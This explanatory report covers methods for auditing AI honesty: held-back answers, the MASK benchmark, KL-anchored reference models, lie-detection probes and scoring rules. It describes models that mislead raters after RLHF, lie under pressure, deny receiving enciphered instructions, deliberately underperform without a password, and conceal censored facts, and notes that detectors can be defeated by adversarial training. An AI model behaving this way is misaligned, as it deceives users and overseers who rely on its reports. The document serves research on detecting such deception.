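# Auditing the honesty of AI models with hard questions whose answers are held back

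## What it means to audit a model's honesty with held-back answers

An honesty audit tests whether an AI model states what it takes to be true. In some audits, the auditor asks hard questions and checks the replies against held-back answers, which the model has not seen and the people who ordinarily judge its work could not find on their own. This is useful to developers because later stages of training often keep a model close to an earlier version of itself. If the earlier version lies where nobody can check, the later one may well keep doing so.

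In February 2026, eleven mathematicians ran an experiment called First Proof, publishing ten research problems they had solved but keeping the solutions off the internet. OpenAI ran an unreleased model on all ten. According to *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI's staff at first thought the model's proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but decided it was wrong after the organisers published their commentary and other mathematicians checked the argument.

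In *First Proof*, by Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026), Paul Nelson, who set problem 2, explains how another attempt at it failed, this one by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro in the organisers' own trials. The model correctly reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral is not zero. It then looked for a function that would make the quantity under the integral constant wherever that quantity is not zero, which would finish the proof. It cited a "standard" result that such a function exists, but none does. Nelson points to the simplest case, where the integral becomes a classical object called a Gauss sum and the quantity typically varies. To a reader outside the field, the attempt looks like sound algebra followed by an appeal to a known theorem.

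AI models' proofs often fail because they work through the routine steps in great detail but rush the hardest one. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) report in *First Proof Second Batch* that referees repeatedly found such solutions in the second round of the experiment. A confident tone doesn't show that a proof is correct. In the first round's trials, AI models could produce confident proofs for all ten problems, but only two were correct, according to Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*.

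The case shows that the overseer (the person or system that judges a model's answers in training or use) can approve a false answer in good faith, and that it can take a specialist to notice the error. None of this shows that a model lied, since ChatGPT may have mistaken the false theorem for a true one.

### Why approval is a weak check

Much of the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant is based on human approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to score answers by predicting which ones people will prefer, and training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This process rewards truth only to the extent that the people comparing answers can recognize it, so if they cannot tell a true answer from a false one, the more convincing answer earns the higher score.

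Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish between whether an answer is correct, whether a human rater approves it, and the score used in training, which approximates the rater's judgment. Raters had three minutes to judge each of a model's answers to questions about long stories, and ten minutes to judge each of its computer programs. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points depending on the set-up, while correctness hardly changed. In one of the story set-ups, raters accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before RLHF and 65.1% after it.

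An ICLR Blogposts article, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, disputes these numbers. The critics examined the code and found that the reward model never saw the stories, and that training had cut them so short that the model lacked the information to answer in roughly 86–88% of cases. With the full text restored, a newer base model and some smaller changes, accuracy rose during training from 49% to 72%. When the critics put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

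It would therefore be unwise to rely on the original effect sizes. But the faulty set-up resembles the situation honesty audits are for, where the judge doesn't have access to the facts. Training with such a judge doesn't push a model towards the truth. Whether it also pushes the model towards falsehood seems to depend on the details, and even ICLR Blogposts' critics accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

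Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study a model's tendency to endorse a user's false belief. They divide the answers a model might give to such a user before RLHF into those that agree and those that correct. Under weak optimisation, training increases agreement if the agreeing answers have a higher average reward than the correcting ones. Under stronger optimisation, rare, very high rewards count for more, so a few exceptionally persuasive bad answers can increase agreement even when correcting answers score better on average. The same thing happens without training when someone draws several answers and keeps the one with the highest score.

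More approval cannot fix this, because the approval itself is in doubt. A developer needs at least some questions where correctness is determined by something other than approval. Wen and colleagues note that this usually requires experts working without a time limit and is too expensive for training or evaluation at scale, but an audit needs it only for a limited set of questions.

### The terms

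*Honesty* means saying what one believes and not stating as true what one believes is false. *Accuracy* is the share of a model's answers that match the correct answers. If a model says two medicines are safe together because it wrongly believes they are, it is honest but inaccurate. A model that notices a gap in its proof and still presents the proof as complete is dishonest, even if the theorem turns out to be true.

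Problem 6 of First Proof shows how measures of accuracy and honesty can give different results. Google's Gemini claimed a proof but ended with a vague account of how to finish it. ChatGPT 5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer and offered a weaker result, which was correct. Neither solved the problem, so an accuracy score gives both zero. ChatGPT's reply looks honest. Gemini's was a lie only if the model recognised the gap in its proof, and the text doesn't show whether it did.

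In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared 27 models and found that accuracy rose strongly with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), whereas honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). Those models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence about current systems. They are still a good reason not to treat a high accuracy score as a sign of honesty.

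Definitions of lying vary a little. Ren and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model intends the listener to accept it. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, drop this requirement and count any statement that the model believes is false. Applying either definition requires finding out what the model believes, usually by asking it again without pressure.

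*Ground truth* is the correct answer, established independently of the model and of the overseer's impression. For a question about the US poverty rate in 2020, it is the official figure, 11.4%, and for problem 2 it is Nelson's proof. An *audit set* is a collection of questions with ground truth, kept out of training and used to test a model.

*Held back* can mean more than one thing, depending on who lacks the answer:

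- **From the model.** The MASK benchmark has 1,000 public examples and 500 that its makers keep private, so that they can notice if a model has merely adapted to the public ones. The facts in them are ordinary and verifiable. Any overseer could look them up.
- **From the overseer.** Wang and colleagues trained a version of Claude, Anthropic's model, to obey instructions written in a simple cipher and to deny having received any. The model can read the instruction, as its obedience shows, and an overseer without the key cannot tell whether the denial is true.
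- **From both.** The First Proof organisers put their solutions online in encrypted form and released the contents about a week later. Until then neither the models nor the people running them had the answers.

A model can lie about an answer only if it has a belief about it, so a model that has no idea of the answer can be wrong without being dishonest. The most useful audit question is therefore one whose answer the model has not been told but can work out, and that the model's overseers could not work out. If the question is much harder than that, the audit measures the model's ignorance.

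### The reference model and the KL penalty

A language model does not store one answer to each question. It assigns a probability to every possible answer, and researchers call the whole assignment a *policy*. Reward training adjusts the policy. Left to itself, it would chase whatever the reward happens to overvalue, so developers usually keep a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, the *reference model*, and subtract a penalty for moving away from it. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

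**expected reward − β × KL(policy, reference)**

The *expected reward* is the average score of the answers that the policy gives. *KL* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. To compute it for one question, take each answer's probability under the policy, divide by its probability under the reference, take the logarithm, and average the results over the answers the policy gives. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and large when the policy often gives answers that the reference almost never gives. The number *β* (beta) sets the price of each unit of divergence. (Shapira and colleagues write the formula with 1/β in that place, so in their paper a large β means a weak penalty.)

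The best policy under this objective has a simple form. Each answer's new probability is proportional to

**reference probability × exp(reward ÷ β)**

So training reweights the reference model's answers. It does not start afresh.

Suppose a question has one true answer and one false one, and the overseer cannot tell which is which. The false answer sounds better and earns one extra point of reward, and β is 1. If the reference model gives the false answer 2% of the time, the trained model gives it about 5% of the time. If the reference model gives it 80% of the time, the trained model gives it about 92% of the time. The reward and the penalty are the same in both cases, and only the reference model differs.

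If the true and false answers earn the same reward, the two models stay where their references were, lying 2% and 80% of the time. Always telling the truth would put the second model at a divergence of about 1.6 from its reference, compared with about 0.02 for the first, and would earn it no extra reward. Because the penalty measures only distance from the reference, it discourages any change from a dishonest reference, including a change towards honesty.

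Shapira and colleagues add that the size of the shift depends on how divided the reference is between the two kinds of answer, and that it shrinks towards zero when the reference nearly always gives one of them. This helps honesty when that answer is true, but when it is false, later training will have difficulty correcting it. How much honesty the penalty preserves in practice depends on β and on how strongly the reward favours the falsehood.

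This is why an audit of a candidate reference has to concentrate on questions that overseers cannot check. The reward can correct a bad anchor on questions they can check, but on the rest the anchor may be the only thing keeping the model honest. Wang and colleagues suggest two other uses for an honest model, which could examine the original model before release or help assign rewards during its training. Both uses require a model that is honest when nobody else knows the answer.

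### Where the answers come from

An auditor can get ground truth that the overseer cannot reach from three kinds of answer. An *expert-only answer* is one that specialists can establish but other people cannot, even with time and a search engine. An *unreleased answer* is one that someone has found but not made public. A *delayed answer* is one that nobody knows when the auditor asks the question but that later events settle.

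| Source | Who knows the answer at test time | When it becomes public | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert-only | Specialists in the field | It may be public already, in a form that outsiders cannot find or follow | The model has read it in training; the specialists disagree or are mistaken |
| Unreleased | The author and a few colleagues | When the author publishes | A draft or a near-identical result is already online; the author's own solution has an error |
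| Delayed | Nobody | When the event happens | The wait is long; the outcome is ambiguous; the model had no firm belief to lie about |

Expert-only answers are hidden from the overseer, but the model may have seen them, so a correct response is weak evidence of unaided reasoning. This matters less for honesty, because a model that remembers the right answer and gives a wrong one has still lied. It is a bigger problem if the model recognizes the question as a test item, because it may have learned how to behave on it. Delayed answers are the hardest to leak, but the model cannot know the outcome either, so it can misreport only its own expectation, for example by claiming to be 95% sure when its other answers imply 60%.

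### Cost, contamination and coverage

Any audit set has to meet three competing requirements. One is that its questions take a manageable amount of work to write and mark. For the second First Proof batch, the organisers recruited thirty expert mathematicians to referee thirty-nine solutions to ten problems, with at least two referees on each solution. Writing the questions is also slow. In the first round, Abouzaid and colleagues estimated that a typical mathematician might produce a few suitable ones a year. Short answers that a computer can mark take less work, but they leave out the long arguments in which a false step is easiest to hide.

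Contamination is the exposure of the model to audit questions or answers before or during the test. Care can reduce it but not eliminate it. A sketch of the proof for one First Proof problem was already on its author's home page. Google kept the queries from the organisers' trial runs for three days and OpenAI kept them for thirty, even with the data-sharing option switched off. Reusing questions would lower the cost of an audit but increase contamination.

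Coverage is how well the audit set represents the questions on which overseers must rely on the model's honesty. Sets built to measure ability can have poor coverage. The organisers of the second batch wanted problems that no standard approach would solve, and the models they tried in advance solved none of the ten. Choosing problems this way suits a test of mathematical skill, but it leaves an honesty audit with fewer questions where the model knows the answer and its overseer does not, and more on which the model may have no correct belief to conceal.

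Subject matter also limits what an audit can cover. Wang and colleagues give two examples of things a model might know that its overseers might not: facts beyond human knowledge, and the model's own goals and plans. Experts, unpublished work and future events can supply ground truth for questions that border on the first kind. No outside specialist has the answers to questions about the model's goals and plans, and a reference model will anchor later training on those questions too.

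## Telling a lie from a mistake

When a model gets a question wrong and the answer was held back, the answer key shows only that the model's answer is false. The model may not know the right answer, it may know it and hide it, or it may be going along with a questioner who has accidentally revealed which answer they expect.

When a model goes along with the asker, it is hard to tell whether it is lying, because the agreement can be sincere. Suppose a doctor remarks that a drug is safe in pregnancy, and the model agrees. If her remark changed the model's mind, the model is saying what it believes. If it still believes the drug is dangerous, it is lying. An auditor can test for deference by repeating the question with the asker favoring the opposite answer, since a deferential model will agree with her whether she is right or wrong. This test shows whether the asker's opinion changed the model's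 answer, but not whether it changed the model's belief, so the auditor needs a separate way to find out what the model believes.

The usual one is *belief elicitation*, which means asking about the same fact without pressure, in several ways.

### How MASK separates honesty from accuracy

In MASK, Ren and colleagues measure honesty by comparing what a model states under pressure with what it answers when asked neutrally. They measure accuracy by comparing the neutral answer with the truth.

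Each of the 1,500 examples (500 of which stay private) has a statement with a value to fill in, the true value, a *pressure prompt* that gives the model a reason to state something false, and usually a set of neutral questions. People wrote the pressure prompts by hand. Some give the model a fact in private and encourage it to tell the user otherwise. Others ask it to continue a draft that already contains a falsehood, or to stand by a false statement it made earlier. The designers left out prompts that claim new evidence, since these could change the model's belief, and prompts that ask for obvious fiction, such as saying the Moon is made of cheese, since following them deceives nobody.

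To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask it the direct question three times. For yes-or-no statements, they add two related questions whose answers should be consistent with the direct answer. If the answers conflict, or the model doesn't know, they record "no belief" and the example cannot count as a lie. A second language model reads every reply and extracts the value the first model commits to, and a program compares the values. A reply such as "some people say" contains no such value, so it counts as evasion.

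The table gives the lie rates that Ren and colleagues published in early 2025 and those from Scale Labs' *MASK*, a leaderboard that scores models on only the 500 private examples. The leaderboard reports the percentage of examples without a lie, so the last column is 100 minus that figure.

| Model | Lies, all 1,500 examples (%) | Lies, private 500 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 2 | 63.0 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 53.5 | 55.5 (March 2025 version) |
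| o3-mini | 48.6 | 51.1 (medium setting) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.4 | 50.9 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 39.9 (November 2024 version) |
| GPT-4.5 Preview | 43.5 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42.9 | 42.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.4 | 27.7 (October 2024 version) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 28.0 | 38.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26.6 | 27.7 |

Most pairs agree within a few points, but Llama's differ by more than ten, so small gaps between two models' scores mean little.

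Ren and colleagues checked the automated verdict against 150 examples they had labelled by hand, and it matched their labels in 86.4% of cases. An error rate of roughly one in seven matters less when a model lies on 40% of questions than when it lies on 4%, where the judge's mistakes could outnumber the lies. As a second check, they took GPT-4o out of any role it had been playing and asked whether its earlier answers were true. Its replies matched the MASK verdict in 83.6% of the cases where it had been plainly honest or plainly dishonest.

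The lying rate also depends on the denominator. MASK divides lies by all examples, including those where the model evaded or had no belief, which Scale Labs puts at about 25–35% of the total. If a model lies on 45% of examples and evades or has no belief on 30%, it lies on 45 out of 70, or 64%, of the questions where it holds a belief and commits to an answer. A model could therefore improve its leaderboard score by becoming vaguer or less consistent, and the forum post *Smarter Models Lie Less* objects to the metric for this reason. Ren and colleagues have replied that a model that always evades has told no lies of commission, and they accept that MASK does not measure lies of omission. For an audit of a reference model, it is better to report lies, honest answers, evasions and missing beliefs separately.

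### Newer scores

Scores have risen a great deal since the paper. The top entry on the Scale Labs leaderboard avoids lying on 96.3% of examples, and Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking) on 95.3%. The best scores were nearly as high in September 2025, the date of Scale AI's *MASK*, a copy of the same leaderboard that lists the same score for Claude and a best of 96.1%. But the improvement was far from universal. On the same leaderboard, DeepSeek-R1-0528 scores 53.0% and Llama 4 Maverick 49.7%. Concordia AI's *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring* found only four models above 80, and 30% of models below 50.

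Early results found that honesty under pressure tended to fall as training compute rose. *Smarter Models Lie Less* argues from later scores that this relationship has reversed, but concedes that the correlation is not strong. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models* tested seven newer models. Most were as honest as the earlier trend predicts, or less, while two were much more honest. Ren and colleagues had already suspected that high honesty scores came more from design decisions and fine-tuning than from capability, and a split between developers fits that explanation.

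Developers now train models to be honest and check the result on MASK. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that this training reduced the model's rate of lying on MASK's questions. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) uses a modified version of the benchmark, and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* has a section headed "MASK-Rectified", so scores from different model cards may not be comparable. Scale Labs also notes that people wrote the pressure prompts to trip up particular models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A newer model may resist those prompts and still lie in response to others.

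### When the neutral answer is also false

MASK depends on the model answering sincerely when it is not under pressure. If the model conceals the same fact with and without pressure, its statement matches its supposed belief, and MASK records an honest mistake.

| Under pressure | Asked neutrally | What MASK records | What may have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Honest, accurate | The model said what it believed |
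| Wrong | Right | A lie | Concealment or deference; or the model was guessing |
| Wrong | Wrong, same answer | Honest, inaccurate | Ignorance; or concealment both times |
| Right | Wrong | A lie, inaccurate | The model dropped a false belief to suit the asker; or it was guessing |

This happens in practice with the Claude model that Wang and colleagues trained to follow enciphered instructions. When asked politely and without pressure what the instruction says, the model replies that it is not aware of one. Asking three times would produce three consistent denials, which MASK's procedure would classify as a belief.

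An auditor who knows the truth can identify cases where both answers agree but are wrong. An auditor who doesn't would see nothing odd in them. These cases could still be mistakes, since a model that doesn't know the answer can also produce them. To tell a lie from a mistake, the auditor has to show that the model could have given the right answer. The auditor can try to do this by changing the incentives, looking for the knowledge in a related task, or examining the model's internal workings.

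### The same question under different incentives

Wang and colleagues framed each of their multiple-choice questions in two ways. The neutral version has an innocent setting, such as a security expert studying attacks in order to defend against them. In the other version, the user announces a plan to do harm, such as stealing a neighbour's WiFi password. They kept only the questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly in the neutral version and incorrectly in the harmful one, and they call the incorrect answer a lie.

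Because of that filter, Claude's honesty rate on the set is automatically 0%, so the set is useful for testing ways to make a model more honest but not for measuring how often Claude lies. Claude would also often have refused the harmful version, so Wang and colleagues forced its reply to begin with an open bracket, as if it had already started to name an option. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves in use should let it refuse and count refusals separately.

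The auditor has to keep all the questions to calculate a rate. Suppose there are 1,000 questions with held-back answers. The model gets 600 right when asked neutrally. When it is asked again with a reason to answer falsely, it gets 450 of those right and 150 wrong.

**reversal rate = 150 ÷ 600 = 25%**

Dividing by 1,000 would give 15%, but this would count 400 questions on which the model has shown no knowledge to conceal. The 25% is a *lie rate* (the share of questions on which a model states something it believes false, among those where it has a belief) only under several assumptions:

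- The 600 right answers express beliefs, and none of them is a lucky guess.
- The model has no relevant beliefs among the other 400 questions.
- The pressure changes what the model has a reason to say, and doesn't change its belief or make the question harder to follow.
- The 150 wrong replies are all assertions. Refusals, evasions and lines in a play that everyone knows to be a play don't count.

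The guessing assumption can fail badly. Suppose each question has four options, and the model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random. To score 600, it must know about 467 answers and guess the other 533, of which about 133 will be right by luck. If it guesses again under pressure, about 100 of those 133 will turn wrong without any dishonesty. That leaves 50 lies among the 467 known answers, a lie rate of about 11%.

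Asking three times, as MASK does, removes most of this error. If the guesses are independent, only about 8 of the 533 would be right all three times. But a model often favors the same option each time, so shuffling the options also helps. The auditor can also reword the neutral question, ask it again, and count how many of the 600 become wrong without any incentive.

The true rate can also be higher than 25%. Suppose the model knew the answers to 100 of the 400 questions it got wrong and concealed them in both conditions. Then it lied on 250 of the 700 questions it knew the answers to, or 36%. Its two sets of answers would look the same as those of a model that didn't know any of the 400 answers.

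The auditor must therefore ask whether the neutral version removes the motive to lie. It does if the model lies only to please a particular user. But a model that hides an ability from anyone who might be testing it has the same motive in both versions, so the comparison won't reveal the lie.

### Evidence from related tasks

Sometimes a model denies having knowledge that its behaviour in other contexts depends on. For example, Wang and colleagues' Claude model follows enciphered instructions that were not in its training data.

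A second model in the same study shows how hard it can be to tell a lie from a mistake. Wang and colleagues trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to solve maths problems at the level of a stronger model when the prompt contained a certain password, and to imitate a weaker one otherwise. They count the model as lying on a question if it answers correctly at least 75% of the time with the password and its accuracy falls by at least 20 percentage points without it. The model can clearly solve these questions, but wrong answers are its normal behaviour. Wang and colleagues concede that it may believe those answers, or that its beliefs may depend so much on context that no single one is *the* belief.

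They offer some evidence that the model can recognize its own false solutions. They showed the model its solutions, without the password, and asked whether each contained false statements. The replies separated false from true with an AUROC of 0.87 (the chance that a randomly chosen false item scores higher than a randomly chosen true one, where guessing gives 0.5). They also had the model write the user's next message. The imagined user pointed out an error after 77% of wrong solutions and 40% of correct ones. This second check is weak, because with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, about a third of those complaints would be about correct work.

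Researchers often test lie detectors on *model organisms*, which are models deliberately given a known flaw. But a model trained to say the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may just have learned to produce the words. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, surveyed seven families of published organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

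So the researchers built their own model organisms, which are models trained to have a known hidden behaviour. They wrote instructions for seven behaviours, including inventing academic citations, deliberately doing badly at maths questions asked in English, and treating the user as a woman while denying any knowledge of the user's sex. They ran a model under each set of instructions on about 2,000 questions, had a second model tidy the replies, and then trained the first model to reply that way without the instructions. They used two base models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, and ended up with 13 organisms because one of the 14 combinations did not lie consistently.

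These are reasoning models, which write out their working (a *chain of thought*) before they answer. Cooney and colleagues discarded every training example in which the working did not clearly show the hidden belief. In one transcript, the model writes in its working that the user is female and that it should deny knowing this, then denies it in its reply.

The training included written reasoning, so the models might have learned to reproduce it by rote. To test this, the researchers set new kinds of task where the belief would be useful but nobody asked about it. One was to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery, where the past participle changes with the speaker's sex. The model organisms built on Qwen 3.5 acted on the trained belief about the user's sex in 60% of these tasks, and those built on Qwen 3.6 in 78%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94%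 of new maths questions. Even a fully consistent model would score below 100%, since some of the tasks have acceptable answers that don't draw on the belief. An earlier organism, which other researchers had trained to believe the user was a woman, assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

If a model claims not to know a quantity, an auditor with held-back answers can set a later problem that cannot be solved without it. A correct solution is good evidence that the model knew the quantity or could derive it. Failure is much weaker evidence that the model was ignorant, because the later problem may be too hard or the model may be hiding its ability there too.

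Cooney and colleagues point out that proving a model holds a belief it denies is circular, because researchers must first detect the belief somewhere, which is already a form of lie detection. Their collection therefore contains only lies that leave visible evidence in the chain of thought. A judge model that read the chain of thought reached a *balanced accuracy* of 0.82 (the average of its success rates on lies and on honest answers, where guessing gives 0.5). They attribute part of this score to how they selected the models in the collection. Detectors that did not read the chain of thought scored between 0.50 and 0.65. They conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

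### Topics that Chinese models censor

*Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies concealment in models that people actually use, which Chinese developers have trained to censor some political subjects. When asked how government policy has affected Uyghur traditions, Qwen3 32B usually replies that the government protects them, but occasionally it describes the restrictions. Because the question is neutral and the usual answer is false, MASK's method would tend to record the model as ignorant.

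To build the test, the researchers had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions, 80 on each of 12 censored topics. They sampled five answers to each question from Qwen3 32B and kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers. They used ten of these to tune methods and 90 for the test. For the answer key, they sampled 20 replies per question from GPT-4.1 mini, split them into single facts, kept those that came up at least three times, and had another model verify each one. This gave more than 1,500 facts. Because the key comes from language models rather than historians, it may share the models' errors.

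The researchers scored ten answers per question by how many facts each mentioned or contradicted. They also pooled the ten answers and counted the model as lying about a fact if it contradicted that fact more often than it stated it. The techniques that most reliably drew out the truth were removing the formatting that marks a conversation, putting 16 unrelated questions with truthful answers before the real question, and further training the model to be honest about unrelated subjects. No technique removed all the false answers. When asked to classify its own answers as true or false, the censored model did nearly as well as an uncensored one.

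That last result is the best evidence that these are not mistakes, since a model that believed the official account should not mark it as false. The occasional truthful answer is weaker evidence, because a model that had read both accounts and favoured neither would also give each of them some of the time. The 90 questions were chosen because they often draw falsehoods, so they can show how well the techniques work but not how often these models lie in general.

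An auditor should ask each question more than once. If a model gives nine false answers and one true one in ten tries, asking a neutral question only once will probably miss the true answer. The auditor needs the held-back answer to know which of the ten is true.

### Looking for recognition inside the model

Police examiners sometimes use a *concealed information test*. They show a suspect the real murder weapon among several plausible alternatives and look for a stronger bodily response to the real one. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) applies the same idea to *activations*, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text.

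The method starts with multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly when it has no reason to hide anything. For each one, Dingeto takes the activations at the last word-piece of every option, and computes

**recognition direction = average over questions of (activations at the correct option − mean activations at the wrong options)**

On a new question, he measures how far each option's activations point in this direction. He takes the highest-scoring option to be the one the model recognises, whatever answer it gives.

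He instructed eight models from five families to give answers that contradicted what they knew. The method identified the concealed answer with a balanced accuracy of 0.70 to 0.87. On questions whose answers the models did not know, it scored 0.28 to 0.40, against 0.25 for chance. It scored 0.85 on a model trained to underperform. When developers had used "unlearning" methods to remove the knowledge, the score fell to the level found on questions whose answers the model had never known. So the method can distinguish hidden knowledge from missing knowledge, which the answers alone could not do in the worked example.

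Dingeto checked that the direction has some effect on what the model says. Adding it to the activations of a wrong option made one model choose that option 18.9% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random directions. The internal signal's advantage over behavioural cues is smaller than you would expect from the main figures. When the task was to tell concealment from ignorance in a password-locked model, the internal signal reached an AUROC of 0.89, behavioural cues 0.85, and the two together 0.93. On another model, behavioural cues did slightly better than the internal signal.

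Dingeto acknowledges that the method holds for models that nobody has trained to evade it, and that adversarial training can defeat it. A developer could therefore use it to examine a candidate reference model, but would be unwise to reward models for passing it and then trust the result. The multiple-choice experiments also use exam-style questions, where much of the task is recognising a familiar answer. Dingeto extends the method to open questions by drawing the candidate answers from the model's own samples, but for an unpublished proof, those samples may never include the right answer.

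### Questioning a pretrained model

The discussion so far assumes that someone is speaking. A *pretrained model*, which is the model before any assistant training, continues whatever text it receives. Its training rewards continuing a quack's pamphlet with more quackery, just as it rewards continuing a medical textbook with medicine. Such a model is an attractive candidate for the reference model because raters have not yet trained it to give answers they like, but it is not obvious what would count as a lie from it.

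The most workable way for an audit to decide what counts as a model's statement is to name a speaker in the prompt, say a careful specialist answering a colleague, and treat the words that follow as that speaker's. The audit then measures the honesty of the specialist as the model portrays her. Treating every continuation as the model's own statement would count the model as lying for writing a convincing horoscope. Another option is to use the probability the model gives to the true answer compared with a false one. This measures something like knowledge, but no one has asserted either answer.

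The choice of speaker can matter more than anything else in the test. Casademunt and colleagues gave Qwen3 one prompt without any conversation formatting. It presents a transcript between a user and a "censored Chinese AI system", adds a comment that a more objective system would have replied differently, and ends with the words "Unbiased AI:". The model then describes the restrictions on the Uyghur language. In some continuations it also writes falsehoods as examples of what a censored system would say, so the same text contains both accounts under different names. Qwen3 has had assistant training, so this is indirect evidence about pretrained models, which should be even less tied to one speaker.

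Smaller changes to the prompt also affect the result. Casademunt and colleagues tried different instructions on the ten tuning questions. The best one for Qwen3 32B was to be completely honest, while the best for a smaller Qwen model was to act as a neutral encyclopedia. Ren and colleagues found that adding one instruction to be honest and truthful raised Llama-2-7B's honesty score by 12.2 percentage points. If an auditor tries twenty prompts and reports only the best result, the score depends partly on how many prompts they tried. It is safer to choose the prompts on separate questions, as Casademunt and colleagues did, and to report the spread of scores across several prompts.

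The choice of prompt also matters when the model will serve as a reference for later training, because the KL penalty applies only to the prompts used in that training. If those prompts address an assistant, the pretrained model's portrayal of an assistant will anchor the training, and an "Unbiased AI" that is honest only under a special prompt will give little protection.

The incentive comparison still works if the speaker stays the same and only her situation changes, for example when a specialist writes first to a colleague and then to a customer. If her answers become false when she writes to the customer, the model may be accurately predicting that such people mislead their customers. In a reference model, this doesn't excuse the false answers, because later training starts from the same probabilities whatever the reason for them.

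## Scoring stated confidence and the choice not to answer

On a hard question, a model may have some idea of the answer without being sure of it. If it thinks its best answer has a 30% chance of being right, the honest reply is to say so or to decline to answer. An accuracy score gives that reply no more credit than a wrong answer, as on problem 6 of First Proof.

When a benchmark gives one mark for a right answer and zero for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", guessing always gives a higher average score than admitting ignorance, provided the guess has some chance of being right. A guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 of a mark on average. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, looked at ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as simply right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, has a graded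 scale, but its rubric may still score "I don't know" below an answer with invented details.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how accuracy scores can favor a model that makes more errors. OpenAI's o4-mini answers almost every question in SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, and gets more than three-quarters of them wrong. Its accuracy is still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which often declines to answer and makes far fewer errors, so a developer who chose a reference model by accuracy would pick o4-mini.

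### Proper scoring rules

An auditor can instead ask the model how likely its answer is to be right, and score that probability. A *scoring rule* assigns a score based on the stated probability and the outcome. The rule is *proper* if a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it actually believes, and *strictly proper* if every other report gets a worse expected score.

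Some scoring rules that look sensible fail this test. Suppose the loss is the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A forecaster who is 70% confident in an answer and says so expects to lose 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. Claiming certainty would lower the expected loss to 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

The *Brier score* squares the distance. Write *q* for what the forecaster believes and *r* for what it reports:

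**expected loss = q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r²**

Multiplying out gives r² − 2qr + q, which is the same as

**(r − q)² + q(1 − q)**

The report has no effect on the second term. The first is zero when r = q and positive otherwise, so the honest report has the lowest expected loss. In the example, the expected loss is now 0.21 for saying 70% and 0.30 for claiming certainty.

Small exaggerations raise the expected loss only slightly, though. Saying 80% when you believe 70% adds 0.01. The proof also assumes that the forecaster wants the best average score, and someone trying to win a contest may do better by reporting extreme probabilities.

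More importantly for an audit, the forecaster calculates this expected loss from its own belief, *q*. If answers of this kind are right with frequency *f*, the actual average loss is (r − f)² + f(1 − f), which doesn't depend on *q* for a given report *r*. The auditor sees the gap between the report and the facts, so a forecaster who believes 90% and says so gets the same score as one who believes 60% and says 90%.

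### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the frequency of being right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the statistician A. P. Dawid's 1982 definition. A weather forecaster is calibrated if, for every probability *t*, it rains on about a fraction *t* of the days when the forecast was *t*.

To measure *expected calibration error*, an auditor sorts answers into bands by stated confidence, takes the gap in each band between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each band by its number of answers. Zero is perfect, but a model can reach zero without telling anyone much. Here are two invented models that each answer 100 questions and get 60 right:

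| | Stated confidence | Right answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% on all 100 | 60 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Model B | 90% on 60 questions, 15% on 40 | 54 and 6 | 0 | 0.105 |

Models A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but an overseer can use only model B's stated confidence to decide which answers to check. AUROC, used here to measure how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, is 0.5 for model A and 0.875 for model B.

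Model A might be dishonest even though its calibration error is zero. If it can tell its good answers from its bad ones as well as model B can, it misstates its belief on every question by reporting 60% confidence each time.

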